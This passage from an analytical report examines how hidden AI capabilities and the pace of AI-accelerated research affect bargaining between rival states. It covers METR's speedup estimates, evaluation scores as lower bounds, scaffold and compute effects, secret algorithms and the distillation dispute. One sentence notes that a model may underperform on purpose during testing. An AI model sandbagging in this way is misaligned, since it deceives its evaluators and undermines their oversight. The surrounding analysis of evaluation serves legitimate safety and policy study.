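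METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this guess to estimate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Going from 1 to 1.9 adds 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, which gives a speedup of roughly 1.7. The estimate is therefore a reworking of METR's numbers, not a second measurement.

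Lifland and colleagues then ran their computer model of AI progress and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure. In the median case, an AI system good enough to replace a company's human researchers arrived in February 2027. When they also required AI to have been speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, which it thought very unlikely to overturn its main conclusions.

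The two speeds illustrate how a lead can grow. Suppose a rival laboratory has the AI tools in November that Anthropic had in May, and is otherwise equally productive. In one month it makes 1.2 months of progress at the old rate, while Anthropic makes 1.7. The gap therefore widens by half a month every month, or three months in half a year, even if neither laboratory speeds up any further. A release would slow the widening, as long as the rival could use the released model.

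Whether AI is helping this much remains uncertain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked out what it would take to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

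Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. This agrees with her own figure, which is encouraging, but both numbers are rough, and hers depends on METR's estimate. If progress had sped up by only 1.4 times, then by her reasoning researchers would need to be about three times as productive, before allowing for ideas running out.

Staff reports have also met with scepticism before. Anthropic's employees reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. Taken literally, this would mean that every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged that very unlikely.

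Compounding could also slow if another input became scarce. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version.

### How many months a rival must allow for

Unreleased models can hide the pace of progress as well as its current level. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could have concluded that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. The scores of internal models ruled that out, and recent additions raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Specialists also underestimated the speed-up. Less than three months before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive forecast from the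 AI Futures Project gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

Company statements did not supply the missing information. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but did not disclose how close that estimate was to 2.

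Anthropic had set a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

AP (2026) reported METR's conclusion on the day of publication, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gave the detailed figures a week later in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). A foreign government could therefore learn the conclusion, but it could not check the reasoning because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

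The cases suggest that a rival should allow for a delay of a few weeks to about six months between a company's first use of a model and the first good public evidence of what it can do. The next table applies different delays to the example, in which A gained 0.02 a month. It assumes that B considers every lead from zero up to the maximum equally likely. It also assumes that bargaining strength rises in step with AI capability, which nobody has shown.

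| Longest delay B must allow for | Risk of failure at the old pace | Risk at twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 0% | 7% |
| 6 months | 7% | 54% |
| 12 months | 54% | 77% |

Early announcements like the one for Mythos Preview could therefore keep a deal safe even at the faster pace, if they included enough detail for a rival to judge the new model. A delay as long as GPT-4's, which would have been a minor problem at the old pace, would be a serious one now.

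Even if B knew the exact delay, it could not work out A's hidden gain precisely. If B knew that A had been six months ahead of its public models for the whole period, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would put the hidden gain between about eight and 18 months of ordinary progress. That range is roughly as wide as the one in the ten-month example and carries about the same risk. For a model that its developer never plans to release, the cases give no maximum. For other models, a reasonable allowance in late 2026 is six months at about twice the old pace, or a year of progress by the standards of 2025.

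## Whether developers know what their own models can do

A company can test its unreleased model as often as it likes, but no set of tests reveals everything the model can do. Some of A's strength may therefore be hidden from A as well as from B.

### Why a test score is a lower limit

A language model on its own only produces text. To search the web or break into a network, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's text to other programs, returns the results and asks the model for its next step. A test score reflects the model together with its surroundings:

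- the prompt, or the instructions the tester writes
- the tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code
- the scaffold
- the compute spent on each task, which limits how long the model can work and how many attempts it gets
- any further training, such as fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of the task

A model that fails a task may complete it under different test conditions, so a failure does not show that the model lacks the ability. A score is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do, unless the model has memorised answers.

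Developers know that tests can understate what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to fine-tune its model for the skill being tested, improve the prompts, have several copies work together and connect whatever tools help most. The company intends to match the resources of people who might misuse the model. The paper gives the company 75 percent on this point and calls for more detail, such as how much compute the fine-tuning would use. A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case even its developer's tests would understate its ability.

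### How much the settings matter

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the British AISI, measured what happens when models get far more compute per task than usual. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Testers normally stop a model after a set number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The team raised these limits, summarised earlier work so that a model could continue when its working memory filled up, and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at each task and, in five of them, found out whether its answers were right.

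| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks using text commands) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
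| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On the software tests, the usual token limits were already high, so there was less to gain. The result in medicine is harder to explain, since the usual limit was low and extra tokens still barely helped.

The team also drew on AISI's earlier cyber tests of an overlapping set of models. On 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The models were told when they had succeeded, which is realistic because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

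Newer models tended to solve harder tasks when they had large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate newer models more than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple techniques and consider their results a conservative lower bound on what the models can do.

The choice of scaffold can make an even larger difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. The simplest, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress, and the third writes a complete plan before starting. Five models attempted 139 questions up to three times with each scaffold.

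On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent with ReAct and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the largest gap between scaffolds from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5 scored between about 76 and 82 percent with every scaffold. A tester who used only ReAct would therefore have put Opus 4.7 about 20 points behind GPT-5.5, but with each model's best scaffold, Opus 4.7 was slightly ahead.

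ReAct also came with different tools, so the scaffold itself may not explain the whole difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among three Claude models, from weakest to strongest, the gap shrank from 25 points to 13 to 3 on the easier questions. On the harder ones it was 26, 22 and 28 points, so better models will not necessarily be easier to measure.

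Academic papers give an even poorer view of what models can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first posted in May and revised in September, identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education or science. It could place 12,668 of them on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best public model of the time, and the gap was growing by about four points a year.

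Most papers didn't state their test dates, so the audit often had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. That figure is more reliable, though researchers who record dates may also choose models more carefully. Even a paper on a current model may omit important settings. Only 21 percent of the full-text articles on models with an optional reasoning mode stated whether it was on.

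Small losses of this kind can compound. If nine settings each preserved 90 percent of a model's performance, and the losses were independent, only 39 percent would remain. Gringras and Salahshoor use this as an illustration and note that real settings interact. They did not rerun any of the tests, so they cannot tell how many conclusions a better model would have overturned.

A rival government can avoid most of this particular error by testing public models itself, but it cannot do the same for unreleased ones.

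### Ignorance that both sides share

Untapped ability does not threaten a deal if neither side knows about it. In the ten-month example, A's chance of winning, p, lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose A's engineers haven't measured p, and both governments expect it to be 0.6. A expects 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, from fighting, so B can offer 0.54 and A will accept. If p is 0.7, A could have done better by fighting, but it doesn't know that. B keeps 0.46, which is 0.1 more than it expects from a war.

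Now suppose A tests its models in secret and learns p. The least it will accept ranges from 0.45 to 0.63, depending on the result, so W rises from zero to 0.18. By the earlier calculation, B's best offer is 0.55 and the risk of failure is 44 percent. This risk comes entirely from what A has learned, since A's models are no stronger than before and B knows no less about them. If B also saw the test results, it could match its offer to them and the risk would disappear.

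A developer knows some of what its models can do beyond their public scores. Suppose public tests suggest that p is 0.5, and B thinks A's private tests may have raised A's own estimate by up to 0.1. W is 0.09, just below d, so B can make a safe offer. A scaffold that nobody has thought of might raise p by another 0.1, but it doesn't add to W while both sides are equally unaware of it. B therefore needs to estimate what A knows its models can do, which may be much less than what they could do under perfect conditions.

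But this ignorance can end quickly. Training a stronger model takes months, while an engineer might try a new scaffold in a week. If the scaffold works as well as the best one did for Opus 4.7, A could sharply raise its estimate of its own strength without any new model for B to detect.

### Paying to learn one's own strength

States sometimes spend heavily to find out how strong they are. Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies how such efforts affect bargaining. In its model, neither state A nor state B knows A's strength at first. A can pay to learn it in secret, and B then makes a single offer without knowing whether A has done so. With suitable numbers, the model is the ten-month example with the option of a test added.

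If B is sure that A hasn't tested, it offers 0.54, the least that an untested A will accept. This is also the offer at which a test is most useful to A. An untested A is then undecided between accepting and fighting, so any news about its strength will settle the matter. Half the time, A will discover that it could get more than 0.54 by fighting, and in those cases it will gain 0.045 on average. The test is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.045, or 0.0225. A generous offer of 0.63 would make it worthless, since A would accept whatever the result. For any offer x from 0.54 to 0.63, the test is worth

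(0.63 − x)² / (2 × 0.18).

If B is sure that A has tested, B offers 0.55, and the value of the test falls to 0.0178. So A always tests if testing costs less than 0.0178, and never tests if it costs more than 0.0225.

When the cost of the test is between those two values, B cannot predict whether A will test. Suppose the test costs 0.020. If B expected A to test, it would offer 0.55, and the test would not be worth its cost. If B expected A not to test, it would offer 0.54, and the test would be worth its cost. The only stable outcome is for A to test some of the time and for B to offer an amount between 0.54 and 0.55. B is willing to offer x when the chance that A has tested is 0.18/(0.73 − x), which makes the risk of war (0.63 − x)/(0.73 − x).

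| Cost of the test | Chance that A tests | B's offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100% | 0.550 | 44% |
| 0.020 | 97% | 0.545 | 46% |
| 0.022 | 95% | 0.541 | 47% |
| 0.025 | 0% | 0.540 | 0% |

The risk is highest when testing is moderately expensive, even though A tests less often than when testing is cheap. As the test becomes more expensive, A keeps testing only if B's offer is tight enough to make the test useful. A tighter offer leaves more of the strong versions of A dissatisfied, which raises the risk by more than the drop in testing lowers it. In this example the risk rises by only three points, which matters far less than its fall to zero once testing becomes too expensive.

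Cheap testing leaves the two states worse off in total, because A gains about 0.028, less the cost of the test, while B loses about 0.072. A still has no reason to hold back, since it gains and B bears the entire loss.

When uncertainty is larger, war can also start by accident, because B doesn't know whether A has tested. If A gains 0.04 a month, then p lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and an untested A expects 0.63 from fighting. B would offer 0.63 if it knew that A had not tested, but its best offer to an A that has tested is still 0.55, which an untested A will refuse. When a test costs between about 0.014 and 0.045, A tests 92 percent of the time and B switches unpredictably between the two offers. The risk of war is 72 percent when the test costs less than that and about 74 percent at the bottom of the range. It then falls to 46 percent as the cost rises and B makes the larger offer more often,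 and it is zero when the test costs more than 0.045.

Gibilisco and colleagues also find that more uncertainty can bring more peace under certain conditions. The uncertainty has to be large compared with the cost of war, the test has to be moderately expensive, and A has to be unsure mainly about how much a war would hurt it, not how likely it is to win. B then makes a low offer that A would refuse without testing. If the uncertainty grows slightly, A decides that testing is definitely worthwhile and sometimes learns that a war would hurt so much that it should accept the low offer.

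For example, suppose A's minimum is still 0.54 on average and d is still 0.1, but the doubt is entirely about A's own costs of war and a test costs 0.039. If W rises from 0.78 to 0.80, the risk of war falls from 75 to 69 percent. When the doubt is entirely about who would win, more uncertainty never lowers the risk. Hidden AI capability mostly creates doubt about who would win, so this exception mostly does not apply to it.

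B may do better if it can make a firm offer before A decides whether to test. Suppose testing lowers A's payoff by 0.01 and B offers 0.57. The expected benefit of testing is then also 0.01, so A gains nothing overall by testing and can accept the offer without learning its own strength. B keeps 0.43, compared with the 0.39 it could expect if A tested, and there is no war. Gibilisco and colleagues think this order of events might suit a scheduled summit, but not a crisis in which a state can investigate its own strength at any time.

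### How hard a developer would test

Gibilisco and colleagues write about armies, so any application to AI developers is an inference. Developers will probably test too much for shared ignorance to keep the peace. In the example, A stops testing only when a test costs more than about 2 percent of everything in dispute. When two major powers are bargaining over their security, even a very thorough evaluation costs far less than that. Apart from bargaining, developers also need to test to learn what they can sell and what might be dangerous.

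Even with enough money, a company may never think to test for an unusual skill, or may have no one who could recognise it. A and B may therefore stay equally ignorant of such skills for some time. The most worrying military skills are less likely to escape notice, because safety teams look for them.

Testing less would be a mistake, because developers would be more likely to release something dangerous and could not easily prove to a rival government that they had left a model untested. If W is large, as in the fast example, A would like B to believe that A hasn't tested, because B would then offer more. B would therefore have good reason to doubt A if it said so. Sharing some of the results would reduce the bargaining risk while keeping the safety benefits of testing, and rivals might even test models jointly.

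A developer's knowledge may also fail to reach its own government. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021, early draft) models a leader who relies on an intelligence agency to learn the state's own strength. The agency wants war more than the leader does, so it sometimes exaggerates that strength. The leader then demands too much, and the rival refuses.

A company could mislead its government in the same way without wanting a war, perhaps to win a contract. Suppose A's government makes the offer this time. Its leading developer always reports that p is 0.7, and the government thinks p is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.5. If p is 0.7, B will settle for 0.27, but if p is 0.5, B will insist on 0.45. Offering 0.27 would give A's government 0.59 on average, while offering 0.45 would leave it with 0.55, so it does better to offer 0.27. B then refuses half the time, even if B knows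 the exact balance. If the company always understated p instead, A might settle for too little, but B would have no reason to fight.

To isolate the effect, Davis assumes that a rival knows a state's strength better than the state's own leader does, which he admits is implausible. The assumption is a little less far-fetched for AI, since a rival that has broken into a developer's network might see test results that the developer has not shown its own government.

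### When the two sides start from different beliefs

So far, A and B have drawn the same conclusions whenever they had the same information. Two governments might instead disagree about what the same test scores mean. If a model scores 56 percent, A's analysts may expect a better scaffold to add 28 points, while B's analysts treat the score as close to the model's limit. They will then estimate p differently, even though neither has a secret.

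Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.7 and B believes it is 0.5. A will accept no less than 0.63, and B will give up no more than 0.55, so no offer can satisfy both. In general, a deal is possible only if A's estimate of p exceeds B's by no more than

d/(1 − d),

or about 0.11. That is the same as Powell's threshold, or about five and a half months of progress at the original pace. When A has private information and W is 0.18, B's best offer still succeeds 56 percent of the time. When the two sides hold firmly to beliefs this far apart, every offer fails. If B thinks more highly of A's models than A does, on the other hand, a deal is easy.

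Scholars dispute whether rational governments could disagree like this. Fearon holds that rational parties with the same information should agree, and he attributes such disputes to the limits of analysts' reasoning about complex technology and tactics. Rational leaders who lacked some of the evidence would know that their own estimates were suspect. Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model in which two states start with different beliefs about who would eventually win. Fey and Ramsay had criticised this as an unnecessary departure from convention. For AI, it hardly matters whether such a disagreement counts as rational, because experts who study the same benchmarks disagree often enough that two suspicious governments could too.

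Slantchev and Tarar show in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that optimism on both sides can also cause war even when they start with the same beliefs. In their model, A is either weak or strong, and only A knows which. If a weak A would accept 0.45 but a strong A would accept no less than 0.63, B does best to offer 0.45 unless it thinks A is more than 64 percent likely to be strong. War occurs only if B is optimistic enough to make the low offer and A is strong and rejects it. If B assumed that tests usually understate what A's AI models can do, it would be more likely to make the higher offer and keep the peace, though it would often concede more than it had to.

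Fey and Ramsay argued that mutual optimism cannot explain war between rational states. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the argument works only because, in Fey and Ramsay's model, either side can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. Neither state has that power in the AI case, since A can leave an agreement whenever it expects to do better alone.

Clear enough evidence can bring conflicting beliefs together. Gibilisco and colleagues cite work by Tchaouchev (2025) on gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. Early doubts about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict, but later battles demonstrated their effect, which brought states' beliefs into line and reduced fighting. AI test scores are easier to dispute than the results of a battle. Two governments could limit such disputes by agreeing on the tools, scaffold and compute limits before a test, and by looking at how scores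 rise with compute instead of relying on a single number.

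## How much secret algorithms are worth and how long they stay secret

A rival that cannot test a laboratory's best models might judge them by the number of chips the laboratory uses, which is easier to estimate. How wrong that judgment could be depends on compute efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method is ten times as efficient as the old one, 10,000 chips can do the work of 100,000, and a rival that only counts chips will be wrong by a factor of ten.

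The mistake lasts until the laboratory releases a model trained with the new method. Outsiders can then measure what the model does, even if they don't know how the laboratory built it. So a secret method adds most to B's uncertainty when A also withholds the models that use it.

### Separating compute from know-how

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to work out how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from its developer's own methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and an estimate of training compute. They then fitted this equation to the data:

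ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and the left side is the log-odds of a right answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent. The period term captures methods that the whole field adopted, the developer term captures any advantage shared by all of one company's models, and the remainder captures whatever is specific to a single model.

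Each term can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first part of the data (to September 2023) and the last (from July 2024), which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Using the same conversion, Mertens and colleagues estimated that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The largest advantage was 61 times.

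They also found that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This is consistent with a 61-fold difference in efficiency because compute grew by much more. The table breaks down the improvement from the 30 percent scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to the 85 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
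|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. A 61-fold gain in efficiency would add only 1.4 on this scale, about half as much as the extra compute. The biggest differences in efficiency also appeared among small models, far from the frontier.

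The 80 to 90 percent figure offers limited reassurance to a government that judges a rival by counting its chips. Compute explains most of the progress over two years because it grew enormously in that time. Two leading rivals at the same moment may differ in compute by a factor of ten or less, and in that case a difference in methods matters much more. The estimates imply that OpenAI was about 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, though OpenAI's figure is so imprecise that the true difference could be zero. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for compute and release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. B could therefore know how many chips A has and how efficient A usually is, and still misjudge a particular model.

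The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also relies on outside estimates of compute for many large closed models, though compute remained the main driver when Mertens and colleagues dropped those estimates. The developer term includes not only secret algorithms but also good data, skilled engineering, and the use of another company's model as a teacher.

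### Why a small secret project gains less

Earlier researchers estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gain came from. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to do equally well. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient. This is less than the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for methods they could not test, the total gain at small scale was under 100 times.

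Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the largest compute budgets of 2017, the gap would have been about 77 times. A later correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data also helped more at large scale. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the combined efficiency gain from all the improvements was about 3,360-fold. The transformer and that correction accounted for 88 percent of it, measured in logarithms.

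If this pattern still holds, A could not get the full benefit of its best methods from a small hidden project. It might also fail to recognise a major advance, since a method that matters greatly in a full training run can look unremarkable in a small test. A would need a lot of compute to see the difference, and large data centres are harder to hide than ideas. A low chip count is therefore stronger evidence of a rival's weakness than a high count is of its strength.

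Small projects do benefit as the compute needed for older capabilities falls. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 over the period that Mertens and colleagues studied. A hidden project could use such savings to reproduce abilities that were impressive two years ago, but this would barely improve its position against a rival at the frontier.

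The evidence that gains depend on scale comes from small experiments. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had under 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. They also studied only methods known by 2023, before reasoning models, which by one estimate were worth a tenfold increase in compute. Most of the gain they found came from one rare change of design, with long stretches of minor refinement around it, so a secret method may produce a sudden jump even while compute grows steadily.

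### Turning efficiency into months

Growth rates from the same study allow a rough conversion of efficiency gains into months of progress, the unit used in the bargaining example. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year and efficiency about 2.1-fold, so effective compute grew about 8.6-fold a year. At that rate, a hidden tenfold gain in efficiency would be worth about 13 months of progress.

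Suppose B knows exactly how many chips A has, but A's methods could be anywhere from no better than B thinks to several times as efficient. With every lead in months equally likely, and each month still worth 0.02, the risks are:

| Largest hidden gain in efficiency | Equivalent progress | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.9 months | 0% |
| 3 times | 6.1 months | 9% |
| 5 times | 9.0 months | 38% |
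| 10 times | 12.8 months | 57% |

The deal becomes unsafe at a factor of about 2.7, which is well within the differences that Mertens and colleagues found, so B could not rely on chip counts alone. However, the growth rates are old and uncertain. B also should not add these months to the delay before A releases its models, because an unreleased model's lead already includes the effect of any secret method A used to train it.

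### How methods spread

A secret method helps A only while B lacks it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes several ways laboratories with less compute learn from those with more. Researchers publish papers, gossip, and change employers. Other researchers work out a method themselves once they know it is possible. Anyone can examine the design of an open-weight model and build on it, though they may not be able to see its training data.

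Researchers who change jobs probably take more know-how from China to America than from America to China. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Richer laboratories can also copy poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their models.

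Theft is harder to assess. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The prosecution shows that secrets can be stolen this way, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can tell how many thefts went unnoticed.

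There is little evidence on how long an advance stays exclusive. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with a fraction of the compute. Both periods are counted from release, and the developer may have used the method privately for months before that. Both cases are also famous successes, and a list of such cases would omit any method that never leaked.

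Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to advance. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them the research. Epoch AI could not tell whether followers need fewer experiments than leaders, because it had data on only three companies.

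The cases suggest that a major advance spreads roughly half a year after its release. A lead that B expects to be temporary is less dangerous than a permanent one. Suppose a secret method raises p from 0.50 to 0.62 for six months, until B has it too. B would keep 0.442 a month during those six months and 0.55 a month afterwards. It could expect 0.45 a month if it attacked at the start, so a patient B would accept slightly less for six months in order to get more later. The argument fails if A can use those six months to build another lead, as it might if its models speed up its own research.

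### The dispute over distillation

Companies distil their own models to make cheaper ones, but the American and Chinese governments are arguing about developers who distil a competitor's model. These developers send the competitor's strong model many questions and train their own models on the useful answers. They copy some of its abilities without learning how the competitor achieved them.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can make a follower several times as efficient, though probably not ten times. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers. On a mathematics contest, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent, compared with 80 percent for R1. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and a follower still needs its own trial-and-error training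 to reason well across many kinds of task.

Distillation also makes chip counts a less reliable guide to a developer's capabilities. Much of the compute behind a distilled model went into training its teacher in someone else's data centre, so an observer who counted only the follower's chips would underestimate the follower. But rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query, so a company that withholds its best model denies them both a teacher and information about its strength.

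In February 2026, American companies publicly accused Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. Just Security reports that Google found similar attempts against its Gemini models. The American government repeated the accusation in April, and on 8 September three of its security agencies published details. Their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. It describes networks of intermediaries that hid where requests came from, and premium subscriptions that whole teams shared. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

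China rejected the accusation the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry replied that distillation is a common and neutral technique and that American companies have distilled Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

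The two governments were partly answering different questions, because a technique can be common and still break the terms on which a company sells access to its model. There is good evidence that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The university's researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

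How much distillation contributed is less clear. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The advisory does not settle the matter. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 did not go on sale until August 2025, seven months after R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain some of the other late entries on the list, but GPT-5 also went on sale after the period the advisory gives for the distillation.

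A better test may be what happens when American companies make distillation harder. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted in April that capabilities built through distillation might not last as defences improved. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing an anonymous source, that Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because of stronger safeguards. New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November and could delay the model further, which would make it hard to separate the effects of the two measures. Z.AI released a smaller model on 23 November and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size, which, if true, means the company was finding efficiencies of its own.

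The disagreement could obstruct a deal. Suppose Washington believes that better safeguards will make Chinese developers four times less efficient, and Beijing believes they will make no difference. By the conversion above, a factor of four is worth nearly eight months, or about 0.15 in p. That is more than the 0.11 at which conflicting estimates rule out any deal.

### What DeepSeek-R1 hid and what it did not

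DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 was the surprise Arnold cited in his AI Frontiers essay. R1 was a reasoning model roughly as good as o1, but DeepSeek had kept little about it secret.

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* lists what an attentive observer could have found about DeepSeek. Chinese media had published detailed profiles of the company since 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its abilities, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. In June 2024 DeepSeek published a way to reduce the memory its models need, and in December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with an unusually detailed technical report. Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually and in public during 2024.

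Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations nevertheless said they were surprised, even though they had a fairly accurate forecast. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI told American officials before it released o1 that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later, within that range, but OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the shock was seeing a Chinese laboratory get there before any American one.

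The low cost caused as much alarm as the timing, and much of the later argument about it compared figures for different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $294,000 | The extra training that turned V3 into R1, as DeepSeek later reported |
| About $1 million | Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the same step |
| About $5.3 million | Chip time for V3's main training run, calculated by Epoch AI |
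| About $1.6 billion | All of DeepSeek's servers, as estimated by SemiAnalysis |
| $944 million | The cost of operating those servers, from the same estimate |

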